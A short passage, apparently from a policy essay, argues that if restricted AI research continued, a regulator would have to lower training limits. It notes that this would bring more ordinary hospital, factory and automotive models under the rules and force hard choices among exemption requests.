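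If some restricted research continued anyway, the technical body would have to lower the training limits to keep the same margin of safety. Each reduction would cover more of the ordinary models that hospitals, factories and car makers use, and more of these users would apply for exemptions. The body would then have to choose between many activities that all looked reasonably safe, and it would need a test for which ones could manage with less training.
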